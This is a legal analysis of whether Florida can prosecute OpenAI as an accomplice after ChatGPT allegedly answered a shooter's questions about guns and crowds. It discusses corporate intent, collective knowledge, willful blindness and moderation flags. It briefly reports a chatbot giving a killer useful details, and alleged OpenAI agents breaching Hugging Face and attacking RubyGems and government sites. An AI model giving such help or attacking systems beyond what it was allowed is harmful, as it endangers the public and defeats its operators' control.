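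Florida's rule is therefore much closer to respondeat superior than to the Model Penal Code, but OpenAI would have some grounds to contest it. Wittman ran the whole Florida operation, so he would probably have counted as a high managerial agent anyway, and Mann's remark about titles was not necessary to decide the case. Both decisions are over fifty years old, and neither comes from the state's highest court. OpenAI could also argue that *acquiescence* must mean more than collecting ordinary revenue. A dealership that keeps the proceeds of a fraudulent sale profits from the fraud, but a chatbot company gains nothing from a shooting beyond whatever the gunman's account was worth to it.

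Florida's legislators wrote the broad rule into the state's chapter on plant industry. In that chapter, *Principal responsible for actions of employees* treats the act of anyone working for a company, within the scope of the job, as the company's act as well, and does not mention acquiescence. Its wording is almost the same as that of the 1903 railway statute in *New York Central*. A defence lawyer could argue that legislators would not have enacted this section if the courts already applied the broad rule to every crime.

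The Florida District Court of Appeal (2014) quotes a civil statute that allows punitive damages against a company for an employee's conduct only if the company knowingly took part, its officers, directors or managers knowingly condoned the conduct, or the company was itself grossly negligent. The land company's board and president knew nothing about the dredging. On Mann's reasoning, a Florida company can be criminally liable for an employee's conduct that might not be enough to make it pay punitive damages.

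Prosecutors therefore have to identify a person at OpenAI who had the required intent or knowledge, but it need not be Sam Altman or a board member. They subpoenaed staff lists and organisation charts, which is consistent with looking for such a person.

### What a convicted company would face

The fines in Florida's general statute are very small for a large company. The text published by the Florida Senate caps them at $15,000 for a life felony, the class just below capital felonies, and $10,000 for a felony of the first or second degree. A judge can impose a higher fine, up to double the offender's gain from the crime or double the victim's financial loss, or any larger sum that another statute specifically authorises.

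First-degree murder is a capital felony. The list of fines has no figure for capital felonies, and the statute's general power to fine excludes them. If OpenAI were convicted of first-degree murder, the crime Uthmeier has talked about most, the judge might be unable to impose a fine. A conviction for a lesser homicide would allow one, and the victims' medical bills and lost earnings might raise it well above $10,000, but hardly to an amount that would matter to OpenAI.

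Racketeering carries larger fines. Under Florida Statutes' *Criminal penalties and alternative fine* (2023), a court can fine an offender up to three times what he gained or the loss he caused. But racketeering requires a pattern of crimes, and one shooting would not be a pattern. The weakness of the ordinary fines gives Uthmeier another reason to want a new law with penalties such as suspension.

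### Adding up what employees know

Large companies divide work among many people, so knowledge of the relevant facts is divided too. *Collective knowledge* is the disputed theory that a company knows everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee could have connected the facts.

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough presented several cheques at the same Boston branch, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until after it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

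The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it for poor internal communications. Judge Bownes, writing for the appeals court, approved the instruction. He reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees and cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee knew everything.

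The crime also required willfulness. Jurors had to find either that some employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The trial judge did not let them establish willfulness by combining what different employees knew. There was evidence for both findings. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". Other staff suspected that he was a bookmaker, but nobody looked into it.

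Judges in later cases have described the bank's guilt as resting on the guilty minds of particular employees, but that description fits the verdicts badly. The jury convicted only the bank, acquitting McDonough as well as Murphy and another head teller, who were charged with aiding the offences. The jurors may have blamed the organisation and nobody in it, which would make the case Uthmeier's best precedent for doing the same to OpenAI. But the bank's crime was failing to file forms that the law required the bank itself to file, and Bownes relied on decisions that treat indifference to a regulation as willfulness. Under Florida law, an accomplice must consciously intend the crime, so being indifferent to whether a murder happens is not enough.

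Massachusetts prosecutors tried to extend the theory to a death in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), decided by the state's Supreme Judicial Court. Julia McCauley, a nursing home resident with dementia, left through the front doors in her wheelchair, fell down eight steps and died. A doctor had ordered that she always wear a bracelet that locked the doors when she approached. An administrator, who had been told to tidy up the residents' treatment sheets, misunderstood and deleted the order. Nurses who were supposed to check the sheets missed the deletion. Her regular nurses knew about the bracelet, but the home was short of staff the night before she died, and the substitute had never met her.

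Prosecutors wanted to add all this together to convict the nursing home company of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires recklessness. Justice Cowin rejected this approach. She wrote that a company has a guilty state of mind only if at least one employee has that state of mind when acting or failing to act, so the negligence of several employees does not add up to recklessness by the company. She also thought it unfair to stigmatize a company with a conviction when nobody in it was as blameworthy as the crime requires.

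Her decision does not bind Florida's courts, but it comes from the court whose rule on corporate guilt Mann borrowed in 1973, so a Florida judge would probably take it seriously. Neither Florida case needed collective knowledge, because in each, identifiable employees had the guilty mind. Even in Massachusetts, the judge in a later appeal about labour-trafficking charges against a cleaning company (reproduced on Justia) still listed collective knowledge as one of two ways to prove a company's guilt.

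In a 2010 civil fraud case, the D.C. Circuit rejected the theory that a company knows everything its employees collectively know. The case required a lower mental state than Florida's proposed crime does. The government said that SAIC, a contractor advising the federal nuclear regulator, had hidden conflicts of interest, and the trial judge told jurors to pool what SAIC's employees knew. The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict because such an instruction lets a plaintiff prove guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who may never have met. The court added that it had earlier been "dubious" about *collective intent*, the idea that a company intends to deceive if its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know.

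Bownes had worried that companies would escape liability by dividing knowledge among their employees. The court in Washington said that in fraud cases, if a company's structure keeps it from learning the truth, a plaintiff can try to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness, either of which is enough under the fraud statute. This is less useful to Florida prosecutors, because neither amounts to conscious intent.

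Even if every court accepted collective knowledge, it would not produce intent. Facts can be added together because each is a piece of information, and it makes some sense to say that an organisation holds all the pieces. Intent is a decision about what to bring about. Suppose that one neighbour knows a family is on holiday, another knows where they keep the spare key and a third knows which drawer holds the jewellery. Between them they have everything a burglar needs, but nobody has decided to burgle the house. (Australian federal law avoids the problem by letting prosecutors rely on a company's culture, as the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Fault elements other than negligence* explains.)

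### Three employees and one attack

Suppose three people at a chatbot company deal with violent users. A tester has results showing that the chatbot often answers people who hint at hurting someone. A policy manager has decided that the chatbot will refuse when a user announces a violent plan but will answer factual questions about guns and buildings. A reviewer, who checks accounts flagged by an automatic filter, has seen one customer's suicidal remarks and questions about past massacres, and has left his account open. None of them knows that he is planning an attack. A week later he asks the chatbot about guns and crowds, gets answers and kills two people.

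Under respondeat superior, prosecutors would have to consider each employee separately. The tester knew of a general danger. The policy manager accepted that danger, and a jury might call him reckless if he had read the test results. The reviewer knew something about this customer and may have suspected more. All three were doing their jobs for the company's benefit, but none of them intended anyone to die, so the company is not guilty as a principal to murder.

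The Model Penal Code gives the same result. On the usual reading, a senior manager's reckless tolerance makes the company liable only if he tolerated a crime by someone acting for the company, and nobody acting for this company committed murder or intentionally helped with one. On that reading, it would not be enough for prosecutors to show that the policy manager was sufficiently senior and "recklessly tolerated" the danger.

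Adding up what the employees knew does not change the verdict. The company now "knows" that its chatbot helps some violent people, that its policy lets such questions through, and that one troubled customer is interested in massacres. That would be useful evidence of recklessness. But the combined knowledge does not include the planned attack, because no employee knew any part of the plan.

If instead the reviewer had read a message in which the customer named a building and a date, and the tester had seen his question about loading a shotgun while checking a random sample, each would know part of the plan. Suppose neither told the other. Under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, the company would arguably know about the attack. Under Cowin's rule, it would have no guilty state of mind, because no employee has one. Even if a Florida prosecutor persuaded the judge to follow *Bank of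 New England*, the prosecutor would still need to show conscious intent, and nobody at the company has decided to help the customer carry out the attack.

In a third version, the reviewer reads the whole plan and believes it. The filter has blocked the account, but she lifts the block because her bonus depends on keeping customers. The chatbot then tells the killer how to load the gun. A jury could infer that she intended to help him. Florida's courts could attribute her crime to the company because she was doing her job and acting partly for the company's benefit. Under the Model Penal Code, the company would escape liability unless somebody senior had approved of what she did or recklessly tolerated it. If she had lifted the block because she shared the killer's grudge, the company would have a good defence in Florida too. If the filter had never blocked the account and she had done nothing,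 prosecutors would struggle to show that she helped at all.

### When no employee wrote the answer

In the two Florida cases, people committed the criminal acts. Salesmen quoted a false price, and a vice-president ordered the dredging. In the FSU chats, software produced the words that may have helped Ikner, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read them before the shooting.

The engineers and managers who shaped ChatGPT's answers did their work before Ikner asked his questions that morning, and they had presumably never heard of him. Anyone who reviewed his account might have learned something about him but did not write the answers. Neither group easily fits Cowin's rule, which requires the employee who acts to have the guilty state of mind when acting.

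Attributing ChatGPT's words to OpenAI is easier than proving OpenAI's intent. Just Security describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision about a customer whom a chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline's defence was that the chatbot was separate from the company. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline answer for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote. However, the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the customer did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada, or the chatbot itself, intended to mislead him.

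Prosecutors could go further and argue that ChatGPT is OpenAI's agent, just as Wittman was the land company's. Just Security expects the dispute to center on whether an AI system acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. Both would be easy to show for ChatGPT, because it is built to answer users and OpenAI's business depends on them. If those were the only requirements, OpenAI would be responsible for nearly everything ChatGPT wrote.

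Existing law does not support calling software an agent, however. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the subject, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to go ahead, partly on the basis that the chatbot app Character AI may be a product. That helps people who sue over a defective design, but a product has no guilty mind that could be attributed to its maker.

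The law professor Mihailis Diamantis makes the best-known case for counting software as part of a company's mind in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He starts from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook and consults it whenever he wants to go somewhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Diamantis argues that, similarly, if an algorithm makes decisions that a company's employees used to make, such as who gets a loan, the law should sometimes treat the information the algorithm holds as the company's knowledge. Otherwise a company could avoid legal responsibility by replacing its staff with software.

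That last point is serious, and Diamantis can also say that a company's mind is already a legal invention. But his theory does not fit ChatGPT easily. A bank's loan algorithm makes the bank's own decisions, whereas ChatGPT was answering a customer, and nobody at OpenAI was relying on the exchange to decide anything. If ChatGPT was part of anyone's mind that morning, in the way a notebook can be, it was part of Ikner's.

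Diamantis's later article *Employed Algorithms* (2023) fits OpenAI better. His test is whether a company controls an algorithm and seeks to benefit from it, much as an employer does with a worker. OpenAI trains ChatGPT, sets its rules and profits from its use, so a court applying this test could hold the company responsible for what ChatGPT does. Prosecutors would still have to show that ChatGPT had something equivalent to an intention to help with a shooting.

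In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for intent. They assume that AI programs have no intentions, and argue that rules requiring intent would therefore let the companies behind the programs off too easily. Under their proposal, a court would compare what the program did with what the law would expect of a reasonable person, or would treat the program as intending the foreseeable results of what it does. The people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not owe the public less care because it has replaced a human worker with a program.

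For civil claims or new legislation, this approach avoids having to settle what goes on inside a chatbot, but it does not work for the charge Uthmeier has described. Asking what a reasonable adviser would have done is a negligence test, which Florida does not accept for an accomplice. Treating foreseeable results as intended conflicts with *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. Jurors may infer that intent from the evidence, but they must be free not to.

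In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider the more radical step of convicting the AI system itself. They take seriously the objections that a program lacks the mental states criminal law requires, that it cannot deserve punishment, and that any penalty would really fall on its owners. They reply that the law already convicts companies, which have no minds either, and that punishing a system might make its developers more careful. They still prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, because the benefits of punishing AI seem too small to justify such a large break with existing law.

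Some of their objections matter less to Uthmeier, because he wants to punish OpenAI, which can pay a fine and change its behaviour to avoid another. The objection that punishment must be deserved still applies. If every employee was careful and the chatbot gave a murderer useful answers anyway, a murder conviction would blame OpenAI even though nobody there had done anything wrong. The company could reasonably be blamed for choosing to put an unpredictable system in front of millions of people, but that would be blame for taking a risk, not for intending a death.

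Abbott and Sarch also sketch how a court might infer a machine's intention from its behaviour. A system pursuing an outcome will track its progress and adjust what it does when something gets in the way. On that test, a chatbot trying to bring about a shooting would suggest another building if the first was empty, or return to the plan after the user changed the subject. The reported chats contain nothing like that. ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions, sometimes offered more help than he had asked for, and at other times suggested that he see a counsellor.

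## Knowing that chatbots are misused and knowing of one planned crime

OpenAI's staff knew well before the FSU shooting that ChatGPT could help people commit crimes. The company had published a warning to that effect in 2023. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone there knew about Phoenix Ikner until after he had allegedly killed two people. There is a lot of room between knowing about criminals in general and knowing about one man's plan. An employee might know:

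- that some users have criminal aims;
- that ChatGPT answers certain dangerous questions;
- that an automatic filter has flagged a particular account;
- what the user of that account has written, having read the chats;
- that the user is planning an attack.

Florida requires an accomplice to intend the crime, and nothing on this list is itself intent. But jurors may infer intent from what a helper knew, and the inference gets stronger further down the list. The most useful court decisions on how strong it must be involve ordinary businesses with criminal customers. None comes from a Florida state court, and several are civil, so a Florida judge could use their reasoning but would not have to follow them.

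### Knowing that some customers are criminals

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun makers over guns that reached drug cartels. It argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales in the United States by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court, applied the rules on criminal aiding and abetting and held that Mexico's allegations were not enough. A manufacturer does not aid a crime merely by knowing that some people will misuse its products, even if it could do more to stop them.

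Kagan also noted that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the companies had helped with. Florida prosecutors can easily identify the crime in their case, but OpenAI apparently could not identify it before it happened, which makes the company's intent harder to prove.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a gunman who killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for the Islamic State. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that allows damages against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to international terrorism. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. It still ruled unanimously for the companies, requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted by Just Security. The companies had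 given the Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and the relatives mostly faulted them for failing to remove the group.

Prosecutors can distinguish ChatGPT from Twitter, which carried messages that other people wrote, because ChatGPT composed its answers to Ikner. That makes it harder to describe OpenAI's role as a mere failure to stop him. The court also left room for liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something unusually dangerous. But the fact that ChatGPT composed the answers concerns the help Ikner received, and it gives a jury very little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

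### What a supplier's sales can show about intent

A supplier's dealings with a customer sometimes show that it knew more than the general fact that its products are misused. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, sold morphine for years to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town. Federal officials had warned the company that it was supplying crooked doctors, and that the average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By the second half of 1939 it was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It also offered discounts on bulk orders and pushed its sales hard.

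In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. Justice Rutledge wrote that the evidence went beyond knowledge and indifference to "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". He distinguished an earlier case about people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, because morphine is a restricted drug with a limited legitimate market. The size of a morphine order can therefore show what the buyer is doing with the drug, and a seller who encourages large orders takes part in the buyer's business.

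*People v. Lauria* (1967), from the California Court of Appeal, is closer to OpenAI's situation. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew some of his customers were prostitutes. He told the police he would open his records if they brought him a specific name, but that he did not volunteer information about such customers. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to commit prostitution.

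The judges held that Lauria could not be tried on that evidence. They listed circumstances in which a jury could infer a supplier's intent from his knowledge, such as charging criminals inflated prices, selling something with no legitimate use, or doing far more business with criminals than any lawful demand could explain. None of these applied to Lauria. They don't seem to apply to OpenAI either, since Ikner used the same service as everybody else and most people use it lawfully.

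The judges also suggested, more helpfully for Florida, that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime was serious. Their examples included an answering service whose operator knows that a customer is using it to collect a ransom, and a man who sells petrol knowing that the buyer is making firebombs for terrorists. Murder would certainly qualify. But the judges did not need this point to decide the case, which was about prostitution, and California's highest court later insisted that an accomplice must act with the intent or purpose of committing, encouraging or facilitating the crime. The judges were also describing a supplier who knows what a particular customer is doing, so their suggestion would be relevant only if someone at OpenAI had worked out Ikner's plan.

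### The FedEx and Backpage prosecutions

Federal prosecutors have tried at least twice in recent years to prove a company's criminal intent from what it knew, with very different results. In 2014 they charged FedEx with distributing controlled drugs, and conspiring to do so, by shipping packages for illegal online pharmacies. According to Just Security, the indictment alleged that drug regulators and members of Congress had repeatedly warned the company, and that it kept shipping for pharmacies after learning that some of their owners had been arrested or convicted. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury.

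Prosecutors dropped the case against FedEx four days into the trial and gave no reason. The judge, Charles Breyer, had asked them to produce two federal drug agents who had dealt with the company regularly and never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. He had also reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended anyone to distribute them illegally. Because he never gave a verdict, the case is better evidence of how hard such charges are to prove than of what the law is.

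Backpage was a website known for its prostitution advertisements. After Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage sought that business. Prosecutors alleged that its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing the ads, coached advertisers on how to get past its rules, and capped the number of reports sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children. The main charge required intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Two executives pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted three more, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of money laundering.

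Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company had built its business around criminals. OpenAI seems similar to FedEx in the last two respects, since its customers are mostly law-abiding and nobody alleges that it sought out murderers.

The detail of the help is less favourable to OpenAI, because FedEx moved sealed boxes, whereas ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions. According to the civil complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office, its answers described a niche product for using one kind of ammunition in another kind of gun, and named "Friday Nights at the Union" as an event that drew large crowds. A person who gives a criminal such detailed help has usually thought about what the criminal is doing, which is why the editing at Backpage was such good evidence. But software produces a detailed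 answer as easily as a vague one, so the detail doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI had thought about Ikner.

Prosecutors would most like to find something comparable to Backpage's cap on reports, such as an instruction to report fewer dangerous users to the police because reporting them was bad for business. An instruction that general would not prove that its author intended the FSU shooting, but it would make OpenAI look much less like a neutral carrier.

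### What a flag on an account proves

An automatic flag is the first evidence that connects the danger to a particular person. How strongly it shows that the company knew of that danger depends on how often the filter is right.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a shooting. Its filter catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one in every thousand other users. Even a filter this accurate would flag about 100,000 people who are planning nothing, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. An employee who knows only that an account was flagged therefore has good reason to think its user is harmless. The figures would be very different if the filter flagged only explicit plans.

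There may also be no employee who knew of the planned crime. If software flagged a conversation but nobody opened the flag, a prosecutor who argued that OpenAI knew of the plan would be counting what the software detected as the company's knowledge, which existing law does not support.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) offers limited guidance on whether knowing about customers' wrongdoing proves intent. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices linking particular subscribers' connections to pirated music. Cox cut off very few of those subscribers, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider must intend its customers to infringe copyright, and that a plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox's knowledge about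 particular accounts, even after many notices, was therefore not enough. But the harm in copyright cases is financial, and a court might expect more of a company that had received even one credible notice about a murder.

### Whether choosing not to read chats is willful blindness

Prosecutors might argue that OpenAI did not know about Ikner because it preferred not to know. The leading decision on that argument is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer bought one of SEB's fryers, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had been willfully blind and treated it as if it had known of SEB's patent.

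Justice Alito drew on criminal cases to set two conditions for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and he must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Alito rejected a looser test that required only ignoring a known risk, because it would have made willful blindness hard to distinguish from recklessness.

A general decision not to read customers' chats fails the first condition, because the relevant fact is that Ikner was planning a murder. Someone at OpenAI may have been almost certain that some user was planning one, but that gave nobody a reason to think that Ikner probably was. Similarly, a hotel manager can be certain that some of the chain's guests use drugs without knowing what is happening in room 214. The second condition is doubtful too. OpenAI could cite users' privacy and the number of messages as reasons for not reading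 the chats, and neither amounts to trying to avoid learning a particular fact.

The willful blindness argument works better against someone who has already seen part of the evidence. A reviewer might open a flagged account, read enough to think the user is probably planning an attack, and close it because reading further would oblige her to report him. A manager might order staff not to open accounts flagged for attack planning, knowing that most of those flags were accurate. Either would come close to what Alito described. Even then, willful blindness counts only as knowledge, not intent, and prosecutors would also have to show that the company kept helping the user afterwards.

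### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In one mass shooting case, OpenAI's staff clearly did read the shooter's chats. In February 2026, according to the Canadian authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. (Florida's civil complaint says she killed nine people, apparently counting her own death.) Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems scanning for misuse had detected her account in June 2025, and that OpenAI had banned her without telling the police.

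OpenAI does not dispute this. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned her but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account. After the police named the killer, the company discovered that she had been using a second account.

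The victims' lawyers describe the same review differently. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty complaints filed in San Francisco in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. According to Claims Journal (2026), the plaintiffs say the company put its reputation ahead of the danger. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says that Chris Lehane, who leads the team, was not involved in the decision. The government of British Columbia has also sued, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

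What the company knew depends on which account is right. Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that it considered going to the police, so its staff plainly thought the chats might be serious. If the plaintiffs are right, some staff had concluded that the user was a real threat. That would put OpenAI close to the bottom of the list, where the inference of intent is strongest.

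Even so, Florida would struggle to convict anyone as an accomplice on those facts. OpenAI closed her account in response to what it knew, which did not help her. If ChatGPT gave her useful answers later, it was through an account that OpenAI says it had not connected to her. Failing to warn the police would not be enough, because Florida's principals law requires an act or word that helps the crime. The plaintiffs who sued in April accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, but theirs is a civil case, so they do not have to prove a murderer's intent.

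The case against the company would have been much stronger if it had left the account open. If an employee believed that a user was about to attack a school and could cut her off, but let ChatGPT keep answering her questions about guns, he would resemble the petrol seller in *Lauria*. Jurors could infer that he intended to help. The law therefore gives companies a strong reason to ban dangerous users quickly, but much less reason to tell anyone about them.

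Prosecutors can't use Tumbler Ridge to show what OpenAI knew about Ikner, because OpenAI's staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's chats about two months after the FSU shooting. Prosecutors can still use the case to decide what evidence to look for. By June 2025, OpenAI had filters for violence, people who reviewed the flagged chats, and a threshold for calling the police. Bond interviewed a man who had worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, so the team already existed while Ikner was using ChatGPT. OpenAI's records should show whether Ikner's account reached that team.

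### What the subpoenaed records could prove

The records Florida has publicly said it demanded are mostly about general danger. The table lists what else prosecutors would need to show that someone knew about Ikner.

| What staff knew | Records that could prove it | On the announced subpoena list? |
|---|---|---|
| Some users had criminal aims | Policies and training materials on threats | Yes |
| ChatGPT answered dangerous questions | Test results, incident reports, complaints from staff | No, though training materials may refer to them |
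| A filter had flagged Ikner's account | The account's moderation history | No |
| Ikner had written about shootings and guns | Logs of who opened the account, reviewers' notes | No, though staff lists would identify possible reviewers |
| Ikner was planning an attack | Reviewers' conclusions, internal messages, any proposal to call the police | No |

The policies could still matter. Prosecutors asked for the dates of any changes so they could establish what reviewers had to do in April 2025. If the rules required reviewers to escalate questions like Ikner's and nobody did, that would suggest either the filter missed him or somebody ignored the rules. If the rules were to leave such users alone, the obvious witnesses would be the people who wrote those rules, and the organisation charts would help prosecutors find them.

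The demand also covers the year after the shooting, and those records need more care. A policy that OpenAI tightened in late 2025 may show that the old one was inadequate, but not that anyone thought so in April. Florida's evidence code also limits the use of later safety improvements to prove earlier fault. Later records are more relevant to the University of South Florida killings in 2026. By then OpenAI had reviewed and banned Van Rootselaar's first account, although nobody has reported that its staff knew anything about the man accused of the Florida killings.

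In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) think the subpoena suggests that Uthmeier is looking for evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk, made design choices despite it, and told the public something different. His request for the company's public statements about the shooting fits that reading. But those facts would mainly show that OpenAI consciously took a risk, which is relevant to other charges but isn't enough to meet Florida's requirements for an accomplice.

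### Internal warnings alleged in the civil suits

Florida's civil complaint, filed in June 2026, follows the same pattern. Quoting OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the state alleges that the company has known since at least 2023 that its models may give "advice on committing crimes". This is the best-documented of the state's claims about OpenAI's knowledge, since the company published the words itself. But the report can also help OpenAI, because it disclosed the danger, and the company would say that it published the warning as part of trying to fix the problem.

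Many of the other alleged warnings concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the company moved the launch up to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. The state quotes one employee as saying that colleagues planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". It also quotes Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control advanced AI, as telling the board that safety came third, behind products and research on making models more capable.

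These allegations, if true, would embarrass Altman in front of any jury, but they have little to do with Ikner. He is not among the five people the state names as having used GPT-4o "to devastating effect". Some of the warnings were about AI escaping human control, a different danger from a chatbot that explains a shotgun. In its account of the FSU shooting, the state does not allege that a filter flagged Ikner or that an employee read his messages. Such a fact would have been the most damaging in the complaint, and prosecutors had already reviewed the chat logs, so the omission suggests that the state did not have this evidence in June.

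The allegations are also easier to make in a civil suit than to prove in a criminal case. The state makes most of them "upon information and belief", meaning without claiming first-hand knowledge, and takes many from press reports. Under Florida's consumer protection law, a violation is willful if the company knew or *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A finding that OpenAI acted "willfully" in the civil suit would therefore not show that anyone there intended a crime, or even knew of one.

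OpenAI had the suit moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. He wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). His motion cites a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. The Hugging Face breach happened more than a year after the FSU shooting, and all three incidents involved software attacking computer systems. They may persuade a judge that OpenAI has trouble controlling its products, but they don't show what its staff knew about violent users in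 April 2025.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement reported by PBS, arguing that there had been earlier cases and that another was bound to follow. She is accusing the company of knowing that somebody would do something like this. Orlando Weekly quotes her complaint as alleging "conscious disregard or indifference" to her husband's life, along with intentional and malicious conduct. Conscious disregard or indifference describes recklessness, and the facts she cites fit recklessness much better than intent. Reese Gourley, a student who survived being shot, sued in August and is seeking punitive damages (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

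In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found on this kind of evidence that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer protection law, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Ramsden and Loring describe evidence that Meta knew of specific, continuing harm to children on its platforms, received repeated warnings from inside and outside the company, and kept the design choices that made the harm easier while misrepresenting how safe its products were.

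The verdict is encouraging for Florida's civil suit, which rests largely on a similar law, but it is a much weaker guide to a murder charge. New Mexico did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, or show that anyone at Meta wanted an adult to abuse a child or knew that a particular adult was about to. Its evidence was also stronger than anything Florida has alleged about the FSU shooting, because Meta had been warned about the same harm that the state was suing over. To match it, Florida would need documents from before April 2025 showing that OpenAI's staff warned that ChatGPT was helping people plan shootings, and that somebody with authority decided not to change it.

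## Charges that need recklessness or negligence instead of intent

Such documents would be more useful to Florida if it stopped treating OpenAI as Ikner's accomplice and charged the company with a crime of its own. An accomplice to murder is guilty of the gunman's crime, so prosecutors have to show that the accomplice intended it. But if a company kills people through its own gross carelessness, prosecutors don't have to show that anyone there wanted them to die. A trial would be about how OpenAI designed, released and monitored ChatGPT. Existing law therefore already covers some of the decisions the September proposal targets. The legal experts interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* thought recklessness and negligence were the most plausible grounds for a charge.

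Manslaughter requires a lower mental state than accomplice liability, but prosecutors must prove that the company caused the death. An accomplice can be guilty even if the crime would have gone ahead without his help.

### Florida's two offences

Section 782.07 of the *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025) defines manslaughter as killing someone by "act, procurement, or culpable negligence" when the killing is neither murder nor legally justified or excused. It is a second-degree felony with a maximum prison sentence of 15 years for a person. For a company, the ordinary maximum fine is $10,000.

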